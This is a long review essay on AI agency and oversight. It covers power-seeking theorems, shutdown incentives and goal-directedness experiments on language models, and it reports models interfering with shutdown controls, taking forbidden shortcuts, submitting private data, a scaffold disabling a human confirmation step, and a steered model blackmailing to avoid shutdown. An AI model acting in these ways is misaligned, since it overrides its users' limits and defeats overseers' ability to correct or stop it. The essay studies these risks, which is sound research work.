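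That doubt returns to Gwern's second argument, that if choosing what to look up and calculate makes a system smarter, a system that can't choose will fall behind. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that Scientist AI could search databases and run simulations, provided that explicit code directs the searches and that success means a more accurate answer. This seems a sensible way to keep some of the benefit, though they leave the design for later work. A commenter on a LessWrong summary of the 2025 proposal worried that if a non-agentic system needs much more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra training might bring back some of the agency the design was meant to avoid. Nobody has measured how large either effect is.

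### Measuring agency inside a model

Other researchers would allow agents but limit how agentic they are. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat agency as separate from intelligence. They divide it into preference rigidity (keeping to the same preferences whatever the task requires), independent operation (going ahead without asking for clarification) and goal persistence (trying other methods when one fails).

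Boddy and Joseph propose measuring and adjusting aspects of a model's agency, such as persistence, inside the network. Earlier researchers had trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to find what a chatbot had inferred about a user's age, gender, education and social class. Those researchers could also change what the model inferred by shifting its activity in the direction a probe had found. With Boddy and Joseph's "agency sliders", an operator would set a target for persistence, for example, on a scale from −1 to 1. A probe would read the current level, and a controller would shift the model's activity until the reading matched the target.

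Regulators could use such measurements of agency to set different limits for different uses. An agent in critical infrastructure, for example, might have high persistence, for reliability, but little independence. Insurers could charge more for more agentic systems, and a law could forbid developing systems above some level of agency, much as emission standards set limits for cars.

Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say the approach still needs testing. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about hard problems, persistence and skill grow together in training, and turning down one may turn down the other. An experiment could settle this with fairly little effort by lowering persistence and checking whether the model still solves problems that take only one attempt. It would be harder to show that the probes measure agency at all. A controller that adjusts the model's internal activity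 until a probe's reading looks right might change the reading without changing what the model does.

### A loop around a good predictor

All these designs face the objection that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by running it in a loop that acts on its predictions. Suppose a scaffold lists possible actions and uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to get the traveller a ticket to Lisbon by Friday. Booking in the normal way gets 0.90, because she sometimes forgets to click "yes" before the fare expires. Switching off the confirmation step and then booking gets 0.97. The scaffold carries out whichever action scores highest, so it switches off the confirmation. Every answer was honest and the Predictor had no goal of its own, yet the whole system removed a human check because doing so helped it reach its goal. A loop can also undermine a slider, since a scaffold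 can restart a low-persistence model every time it stops before finishing.

The 2025 proposal concedes that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way. In the LessWrong discussion, one critic argued that agentic and non-agentic systems differ little anyway, because a network that grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it grades highest.

A defender of the proposal replied that an agent is worrying because it chooses its outputs to bring about a result, even if people try to prevent it, and changes what it says when they respond differently. A truthful predictor gives the same answer whatever people plan to do with it, so they stay in control of what happens next. The defender also argued that a system trained for years on a company's share price would almost certainly be a powerful agent, and nobody could use it as anything else. Someone with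 a predictor, however, can choose whether to add a loop. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add that the goal in a loop is written in code, where people can read and change it, and that the guardrail can veto an action before the scaffold carries it out.

This is a good answer to the claim that a predictor is no safer than an agent, but it doesn't show that the combined system is safe. The 2026 paper's proof doesn't cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor. The guardrail checks only for harms its designers specified, and they might not have thought of the confirmation step. Many small actions could each pass the check and still add up to serious harm, so the paper has to assume separately that they won't. Another commenter asked whether a truthful system could still steer the world if people did what it recommended, for example by loading the code it wrote into a robot.

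The reply also assumes that whoever runs the loop wants the guardrail. Someone with a copy of the Predictor could leave it out, and Gwern's argument gives them a commercial reason to if the guardrail slows the system down. The 2025 proposal relies on security measures and the law to prevent this.

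## Arguments that agency makes a system harder to oversee and predict

A system that runs an honest predictor in a loop may turn off a confirmation step because bookings then succeed more often. Writers on AI risk give several reasons to expect more such problems as systems become more agentic, and some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

### The chess robot

The best-known argument concerns instrumental goals, which serve some further goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

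His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no chess. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then play less chess. These reasons all follow from its goal and don't require a fear of death or an evolved instinct.

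The robot would have to foresee being switched off and be able to affect whether that happens, which an ordinary chess engine cannot do. Omohundro's argument therefore requires the robot to have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, as well as a goal.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk transcript, Omohundro also argued that self-improving systems will turn themselves into ideal economic agents to avoid losses like those from a money pump. This claim has the same weaknesses as the coherence argument. The chess robot example doesn't depend on this claim, since even an agent with inconsistent preferences could work out that it won't play chess while it is switched off.

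Omohundro admits exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he calls such goals "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems. But they may not be rare among possible goals.

### Three outcomes against one

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this into a mathematical question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. They asked what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions.

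Suppose an agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for good. The other opens a corridor to three rooms, and the agent can settle permanently in whichever it likes. If the agent cares about its average reward over a very long time, only the place where it ends up matters. Now draw a reward for each of the four places at random, independently and from the same range. Each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in four and the optimal policy avoids it three times in four. With $n$ rooms, the share that avoids shutdown is

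$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 90% for nine rooms and 99% for ninety-nine.

The theorem doesn't require random draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in many environments, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour ending up elsewhere as favour any one state that the agent can't leave.

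They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from state $s$ onwards under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in $s$, because the agent can't affect it. $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward that comes one step later, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

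An agent can have power in this sense without having power over anyone. One of the paper's examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which being caught by a ghost ends the game and staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

Turner and colleagues list several limits of their theorem. It is about optimal policies in finite settings where the agent can observe everything, and trained systems are rarely optimal at difficult tasks. Designers also don't pick rewards at random. The paper's claim that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), drops the requirement of optimality. It covers many procedures whose choices someone can redirect by changing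 a setting, such as which outcome earns the reward.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the result to agents that have learned a goal in training. Their agent arrives in a situation unlike any it met in training, where one action would shut it down. Many goals fit its training equally well, because goals that differ only about unfamiliar states produce the same behaviour in familiar ones. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of another new state that the agent could return to repeatedly gives a goal that still fits the training but favours staying on. If there are $n$ such states, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that don't, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour staying on, which is again three-quarters when $n = 3$.

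The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks at random among the goals that fit the training data, and that the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. It also assumes that shutdown never came up in training and that the agent can't return to any state it knew. The assumption about shutdown may matter most in practice, because developers could include shutdowns in training and reward the model for accepting them. The proof would then no longer apply as it stands, although the model might still learn to accept shutdown only in situations like those in training.

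### From a useful goal to a pursued one

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that anyone forecasting catastrophe has to show that AI agents would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would disempower humanity to get it.

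Thorstad also objects to the way the argument counts states. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, the best of the twelve states is in Dreamland three times in four. By the same reasoning as before, most agents should now enter Dreamland. He says that defenders of the theorem can accept this, in which case the danger is easy to fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to what agents will do.

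This is a strong objection to reading "three times in four" as a forecast about real systems. It is weaker against Omohundro's chess robot argument, which doesn't count outcomes. The robot plays no chess in Dreamland, however finely someone divides Dreamland up. It is still uncertain how strong the robot's reason is compared with whatever else it has learned to care about. *The Veto Variable* similarly concedes that knowing the direction of such a pressure without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the argument needs substantial extra assumptions to show that shutting systems down will be catastrophically difficult.

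Thorstad expects language models to have learned enough about morality to avoid pursuing a goal by harmful means. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Its answer is decent evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence of what a model will do when it is carrying out a task and a shortcut is available.

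In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, the model had to finish some analyses before a virtual machine shut down, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown controls. Models took the shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the researchers blocked the official route, but telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

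The rise fits Omohundro's account fairly well, since a means to an end should become more attractive when the other means stop working. But several of the shortcuts, such as taking another team's budget, had nothing to do with staying switched on, and the researchers don't claim to know why the models took them. Evidence about self-preservation is thinner. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies and calls them weakly positive. Both relied on conspicuous conditions, so they can't distinguish an instrumental motive from a simpler reaction to the scenario. *SurvAIval* (2026), a newer test, leaves motives aside and counts any action by which an agent prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. It notes that clearer instructions reduce such behaviour only partly, if at all.

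### More steps between checks

A system can also become harder to oversee even if it has no goals that its users don't share. The longer it works between human checks, the more chances it has to go wrong without anyone noticing.

Suppose that each unwatched step carries a 0.1% chance of a serious deviation, such as deleting the wrong folder, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one deviation in 1,000 steps is

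$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63%, compared with 1% for ten steps and just under 10% for a hundred. Better models make fewer errors per step, but people respond by giving them longer tasks. If the error rate falls tenfold and the runs become ten times as long, the chance is still 63%.

Real errors are not independent. A system that misreads its instructions at the start may get hundreds of later steps wrong as a result, and each mistake stays in the record it reads before its next step. The system can also repair an error that a later step reveals. If we know only that the average rate is 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one deviation in 1,000 steps could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. Suppose one run in a hundred rests on a misunderstanding and goes wrong at a tenth of its steps, while the other runs go perfectly. The average is still 0.1% per step, but only about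 1% of runs contain any deviations, with about a hundred in each.

The shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded were clustered too. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of them, and three of the seven tasks for 84.9%. Those two models took shortcuts in about 17% of their runs and the other eight in about 2%, so the overall rate of 5.1% is a poor guide to either group. Copies of one model can also go wrong together, as when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A second copy of a model may make the same mistake as the first, so it is a poor check on it.

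An agent's speed makes its work harder to check. An agent that takes a step every two seconds finishes 1,000 steps in about 33 minutes. A person who spends a minute on each step needs almost 17 hours to review them. She could instead check every hundredth step, which might limit how long an error continues before she notices it, though it wouldn't make errors rarer.

An agent chooses each step in response to the last, so nobody can list its steps beforehand. A payroll program may also run for thousands of steps with nobody watching, but its programmers fixed the steps in advance and can test them before payday. That difference is due to agency, whereas the number of unwatched steps is a matter of autonomy. People can reduce that number by adding checks, but the checks take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

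### A reason to influence the overseer

Most safety inspection relies on the thing being inspected having no stake in the result. A crack in a bridge, for example, is the same whether or not an engineer is looking for it. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is dangerous but passive, with an AI system that sought power, which would work against attempts to stop it.

If overseers can stop or alter a system, their beliefs about it affect whether it reaches its goal. A system that has a goal and understands this has an instrumental reason to influence those beliefs. *The Veto Variable* treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal is. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with a misaligned goal would behave as people prefer only while it expected them to penalise other behaviour. Its good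 behaviour under supervision would then be poor evidence of how it would act unsupervised.

If this is right, agency weakens the evidence that oversight depends on, and adding more of the same evidence may not help much. For example, an overseer who checks one step in a hundred can learn reliably about a system that makes errors at random, but may learn much less about one that takes the sampling into account. A long or fast run does not by itself weaken the evidence in this way.

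However, not every goal gives a system a reason to influence its overseers. A system whose goal is to give its users an accurate picture of its work would serve that goal by reporting its own mistakes. The incentive may also be very weak when the overseers want the result the system is pursuing and are unlikely to interfere. For example, the traveller's booking system gains nothing by misleading her if she is happy with the flight it chose.

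A passive tool has no reason to influence anyone, but it can still mislead the people judging it. A chatbot that has learned to flatter its raters out of habit, for example, misleads them without any plan to affect what they do. Such a habit probably stays the same when the raters change their methods, so they can learn to correct for it, while an agent could adapt to the new methods.

### Predicting the result and predicting the moves

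Agency can make a system easier to predict. A club player who faces a top chess engine can't foresee its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can confidently predict that she will lose. Similarly, the traveller may not know whether her system will book through Manchester or London, or change its plan halfway, but if it is good at its job, she can expect to reach Lisbon.

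The next step of a non-agentic system is usually easier to predict than the eventual result. Someone who has read a payroll program's code knows exactly what it will do next, but has to trace the effects to find out what happens if an employee has two contracts. An observer who knows an agent's goal can predict the result without working out the steps, and the prediction is more reliable when the agent is more capable.

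This works only if the observer is right about the goal. Thorstad recalls an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for minimizing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. An observer who thought its goal was to keep the tomatoes watered would have predicted that it would continue watering them. A less capable agent might never have discovered the bucket and would have done so, so in this case greater capability made the prediction worse. Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems with crude goals, and that a language model can understand what people mean by an instruction. That should make such mistakes rarer, but it doesn't help an observer who is wrong about which goal the model has learned.

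In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers what we can predict about an agent whose goal is unknown. The agent maximises its expected utility, and its goals are random, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values. Tarsney proves that if one option lets this agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens its possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small risk to get it. Staying on roughly counts as the wider option when the alternative is being switched off, because a running agent can usually do nothing and get the same result.

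But most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others. An agent that spends its budget on faster computers, for example, can't spend it on flights. Tarsney proves that in many such cases no general notion of power ranks the options, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can't use power to predict its choice. He thinks these predictions improve for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would make almost everything they might want available at once.

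All these predictions also assume that the system acts consistently. A system whose choices vary from run to run can be unpredictable even to people who know its goal.

### Harm without agency

A system with very little agency can still do great harm, because people can supply the goal and the plan. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own and carried out a plan its makers had developed over years. A question-answering system with no goals could likewise help someone design a weapon. Such misuse does, however, keep a person involved at every stage, which limits how many systems one attacker can direct and may leave messages and payments for the police to find. More agentic systems loosen that limit, so agency can also make misuse worse.

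People can also rely too much on a program that makes no choices. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices, many of them after an accounting program called Horizon wrongly showed money missing from their branches. The resistance to correction came from the Post Office and its lawyers, who defended Horizon for years, rather than from the program itself.

Simple systems can also do damage together that none of them would do alone. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then largely recovered. US regulators found that an investment fund had used a program to sell a very large number of futures contracts at a rate tied to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. People had little time to understand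 what was happening. But prices steadied when the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. None of the programs had tried to prevent the pause.

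## Experiments on whether language models pursue the goals they are given

Suppose the traveller asks her booking system for the cheapest way to Lisbon, and it returns a fare £40 above the lowest available. It may have been unable to find the cheaper ticket, or it may have checked one website when it could easily have checked five. She can't tell which from the fare alone, but only in the second case did the system fail to pursue her goal as well as it could.

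In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured what each model could do, then checked how much of that ability it used when it had a larger goal.

### Ability and effort

Everitt and colleagues' score for goal-directedness compares a model's average result with what chance would produce and with what the model could achieve at its best:

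$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks (the numbers here are invented). Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 14 cm on average. If the model made full use of its ability to measure blocks, it would average 18 cm, but it actually averages 16 cm. Its score is

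$$\frac{16 - 14}{18 - 14} = 0.5$$

A clumsier model that could average only 16 cm at its best would score 1 for the same towers, because it would be using all its ability. MacDermott and colleagues' formula can't distinguish the two models, since it is based only on what a system does. On the new scale, a model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. A score above 1 would mean that the testers had underestimated the model's ability.

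Nobody can directly observe what a model would achieve at full effort, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it. For the tower task, they first give the model the smaller job of working out the height of one block, and record its errors. A simulation then takes the blocks from the real task, adds an error of the same kind to each height, picks the two blocks that now seem tallest and records how tall they really are. The average over 10,000 simulations is the estimate of what the model would achieve at full effort.

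### Towers of blocks

The models worked in a text-only world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model typed commands to measure or stack blocks, and a program replied with the result. Each measurement was off by a random amount, typically about 10% of the block's height. The instructions described this error and set no limit on the number of measurements.

Averaging repeated measurements makes mistakes much less likely, so the number of readings is a visible sign of effort. If one block is 8 cm tall and another is 8.5 cm, comparing a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Comparing the averages of 16 readings of each does so only about 4% of the time.

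| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, as nearly equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The same three, and building towers to order |
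| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

In the tasks that involved building two towers, the program replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and added a stray Wikipedia passage to a fifth of its replies, which made the tasks harder.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models 30 times on each combination of task and number of blocks. The models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the program's replies. All eight models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are poor evidence of how strongly the agents of late 2026 pursue the goals they are given.

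Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, though the tasks were modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to measure the blocks themselves, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks only once, though it was able to take more measurements and had no limit on them. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead without doing so and built a poor pair of towers.

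Models can also lose track of things as a conversation gets longer, which might explain the same results. To check, the researchers led the three Gemini models through the steps one at a time, in a single conversation at least as long as the one in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the task themselves. Length therefore isn't the main explanation, although it did sometimes worsen Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance.

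GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but they did no better than the other models when they had to plan the towers first. Across the eight models, ability on the separate parts of the task had no strong relationship with goal-directedness. This is weak evidence against the idea that more capable models automatically pursue goals harder. But the two highest scorers were also among the newest models, and eight models are too few to settle the question.

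The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two simpler tests mostly gave the same ranking. One measured whether a model would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell, and the other counted how many readings a model took when measuring was its only job. Everitt and colleagues conclude that goal-directedness seems to be a property of the model rather than of the task. That may be right, but all these tests involve blocks, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. Counting readings also can't distinguish persistence from getting stuck repeating the same command, which weaker models sometimes did.

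Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when its instructions urged it to "really go for it" and worse when they suggested that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below the level predicted from its abilities.

Another possible explanation for the missing measurements is that developers trained these models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once could be pursuing those aims effectively. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their score covers only the goal in the prompt. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model is barely agentic, because the model might be strongly directed towards something else that its training rewarded.

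### Too little checking, too much finishing

Other researchers found agents that pursued their assigned goals too hard. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested computer-operating agents on tasks where a sensible person would stop or ask. It defines "blind goal-directedness" as a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether doing so is feasible, safe or reliable. For example, an agent might decide to submit someone's private data because the task seems to call for it.

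The agents showed this tendency in 80.8% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, at 63.3% and 65.5%, and carried the action through in 38.9% and 35.5% of cases. Some small models carried it through even less often, mainly because they weren't able to. Models trained specifically to use computers did better than general-purpose ones, so training for agentic work doesn't seem to make the problem worse in any simple way. The tasks were designed to expose this weakness, so 80.8% isn't an estimate of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

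Models that don't try hard enough and agents that try too hard may have something in common. Gemini 1.5 Pro built its towers after measuring each block only once, and the computer-using agents went ahead without checking whether they should. Both carried on with the task when a careful person would have paused. However, neither experiment tests whether the same habit caused both behaviours, and their scores measure different things.

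Some evidence comes from newer models playing Risk, a board game about conquering territories. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans that models wrote during timed games. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Gemini mentioned it more often as it got closer to winning, and in every plan once it held 20 or more territories. The average gain was 5.2 territories on turns with such a mention and 4.1 on turns without one.

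That difference is hard to interpret because the comparison pools all the models. It may exist only because Gemini gained more territory for other reasons, or because players mention victory when they are already doing well. A model can also pursue a goal without writing it down, as a chess engine does when it plays for checkmate.

### A grid with a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published, and also examined the inside of the network. The model received a grid drawn in text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and a goal, and chose one move at a time. The researchers instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

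The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open to maze-like. The model's accuracy, meaning the share of its moves that lay on a shortest route, fell as the task got harder, from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% with no internal walls to 66.6% in mazes.

The researchers then altered 300 grids without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model probably wasn't relying on a trick that works only in one orientation, such as always heading right. But the test is for a consistent rise or fall, so it could miss a habit that helped in some grids and hurt equally in others.

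In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. Fetching the key is a clear example of an instrumental goal. The model succeeded in 100% of these runs.

When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. It made few wrong moves in these grids, but 75% of those moves went towards the key. A third layout had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids with no key (71.4% against 75.5%).

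Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that the instructions didn't fully suppress this association. A simpler possibility is that the instructions may have made the key seem important, because they explained at some length how keys work and that a locked door requires one. Either way, an observer who assumed that the model's moves were aimed only at reaching the goal would have mispredicted some of them.

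GPT-OSS-20B had much more trouble when it could see only the squares it had already come near. It went back over old ground and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same two mistakes in a few tests. In its written reasoning, it concentrated on its current position and largely ignored earlier moves. Arghal and colleagues attributed these mistakes to a lack of ability and left the partly hidden grids out of their main experiments.

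All these experiments used goals that a person had just written into the prompt, in worlds of a few blocks or squares. The runs were also short. Everitt and colleagues usually gave up on a run after about a hundred steps, and the grids with keys allowed 30 moves. An agent that works for days has to keep to its goal through interruptions, notes to itself and changes of plan, and these results don't show how well a model would do that.

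### A map and a plan in the activations

A wrong turn can come from a mistaken belief about where the goal is, so Arghal and colleagues also tried to find out where the network represents the goal as being.

As a network processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers recorded the model's activations on many grids, trained a probe to predict from them what each square contained, and tested the probe on other grids. If a probe does well on new grids, the activations contain information about the squares. Boddy and Joseph's sliders would also rely on this kind of tool.

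A simple probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, got 39.1% of squares right in 11 by 11 grids, and a small neural network got 75.7%. The decoded map usually included the true positions of the model and the goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares as well and was less precise about walls. The probe's best guess for either position was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids.

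Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with this map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% on average were right according to the map. This is consistent with many errors coming from an inaccurate map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

The evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. If the goal is above and to the left in an open grid, two of the four possible moves are correct, so even random moves would often agree with the map. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were correct in the real grid, but only 82.5% were correct according to the map. If the model steered by the map, its moves should fit the map better than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think the map did worse because they reduced an imprecise position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the map accounted for more moves than the real grid did,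 but allowing more squares also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model had written any reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. For sequences of five moves, the probe was more accurate with activations from before the reasoning, getting all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of reading the map from the activations also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%.

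Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the general layout and a rough long-range plan towards the next move. Alternatively, the network may no longer need to keep track of the map at that point in the text, because it can look back at its own written reasoning. Beating random guessing is also weak evidence of a plan. Routes often run straight for several squares, so a probe that had picked up only the general direction of the goal would sometimes get five moves right.

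### Present but unused

Extracting a plan from a network's activations with a probe doesn't show that the network uses the plan to choose what to do. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. A powerful probe might also compute the route itself from information about the squares. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by trying probes of different sizes, and larger ones didn't consistently do better.

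Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of information that is present in a model but unused. When researchers asked a model what colour grass is, two features (patterns of activity) that both seemed to represent "green" became active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed mainly into the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

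To find out whether a network uses a plan, researchers have to change the plan and see what happens. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing the network's activations with ones from a run in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing the activations at a single layer didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts, possibly because the network keeps the same information in several places. Replacing them at every layer always changed the move, but that is close to showing the network a different grid, so it is little evidence that the network uses the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues still regard the causal link as an open problem.

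Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, looked at how the model completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". So the model had picked a likely ending in advance, and the choice affected what it wrote.

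That study examined one model in great detail. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, developed much simpler tests that they could run on many models. They found across models that changing the activations directly, which is known as steering, could change the coming rhyme or the answer to a question.

Planning a rhyme is planning on a very small scale, since it covers only a single line of verse. A network could learn to do it just by predicting text, because poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind. It doesn't suggest that the network has any goal beyond the poem.

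Reinforcement learning can produce planning too. In a 2025 study cited by Arghal and colleagues, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Planning helps because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out again. The network had no built-in search procedure and learned only from rewards. Bush and colleagues used probes to read where it was going to push the boxes. When they altered its activations to represent a different route, the network tended to follow that route. This is better evidence than a probe alone, and it supports the view that training on completed tasks can teach a network to choose actions by their results. However, the network is tiny compared with a language model and has only had one kind of goal.

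### Goals nobody assigned

In all these studies, the researchers knew what they were looking for. They could train a probe to find the goal square because they had put it there and could label its location. They would not have such labels for a goal that a model picked up by accident.

Tools that describe activations in ordinary language might help, because the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns a set of activations into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information in the activations.

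When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed such findings by other methods. This confirmation matters because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could develop wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The descriptions did become more informative as training went on.

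Interpreting individual features remains difficult. Anthropic's researchers took ten groups of similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group affecting the model's answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Given examples of text that activated each feature, it scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With more information, including what each feature feeds into, its score improved to 0.355.

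The same researchers tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Normally the model recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Amplifying one of the features made it blackmail the person, but amplifying the others didn't. This shows that the network contains something that can drive self-preserving behaviour, but not that the model has a goal of staying in operation when nobody is altering its activations.

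Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely, in terms of their parts and how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

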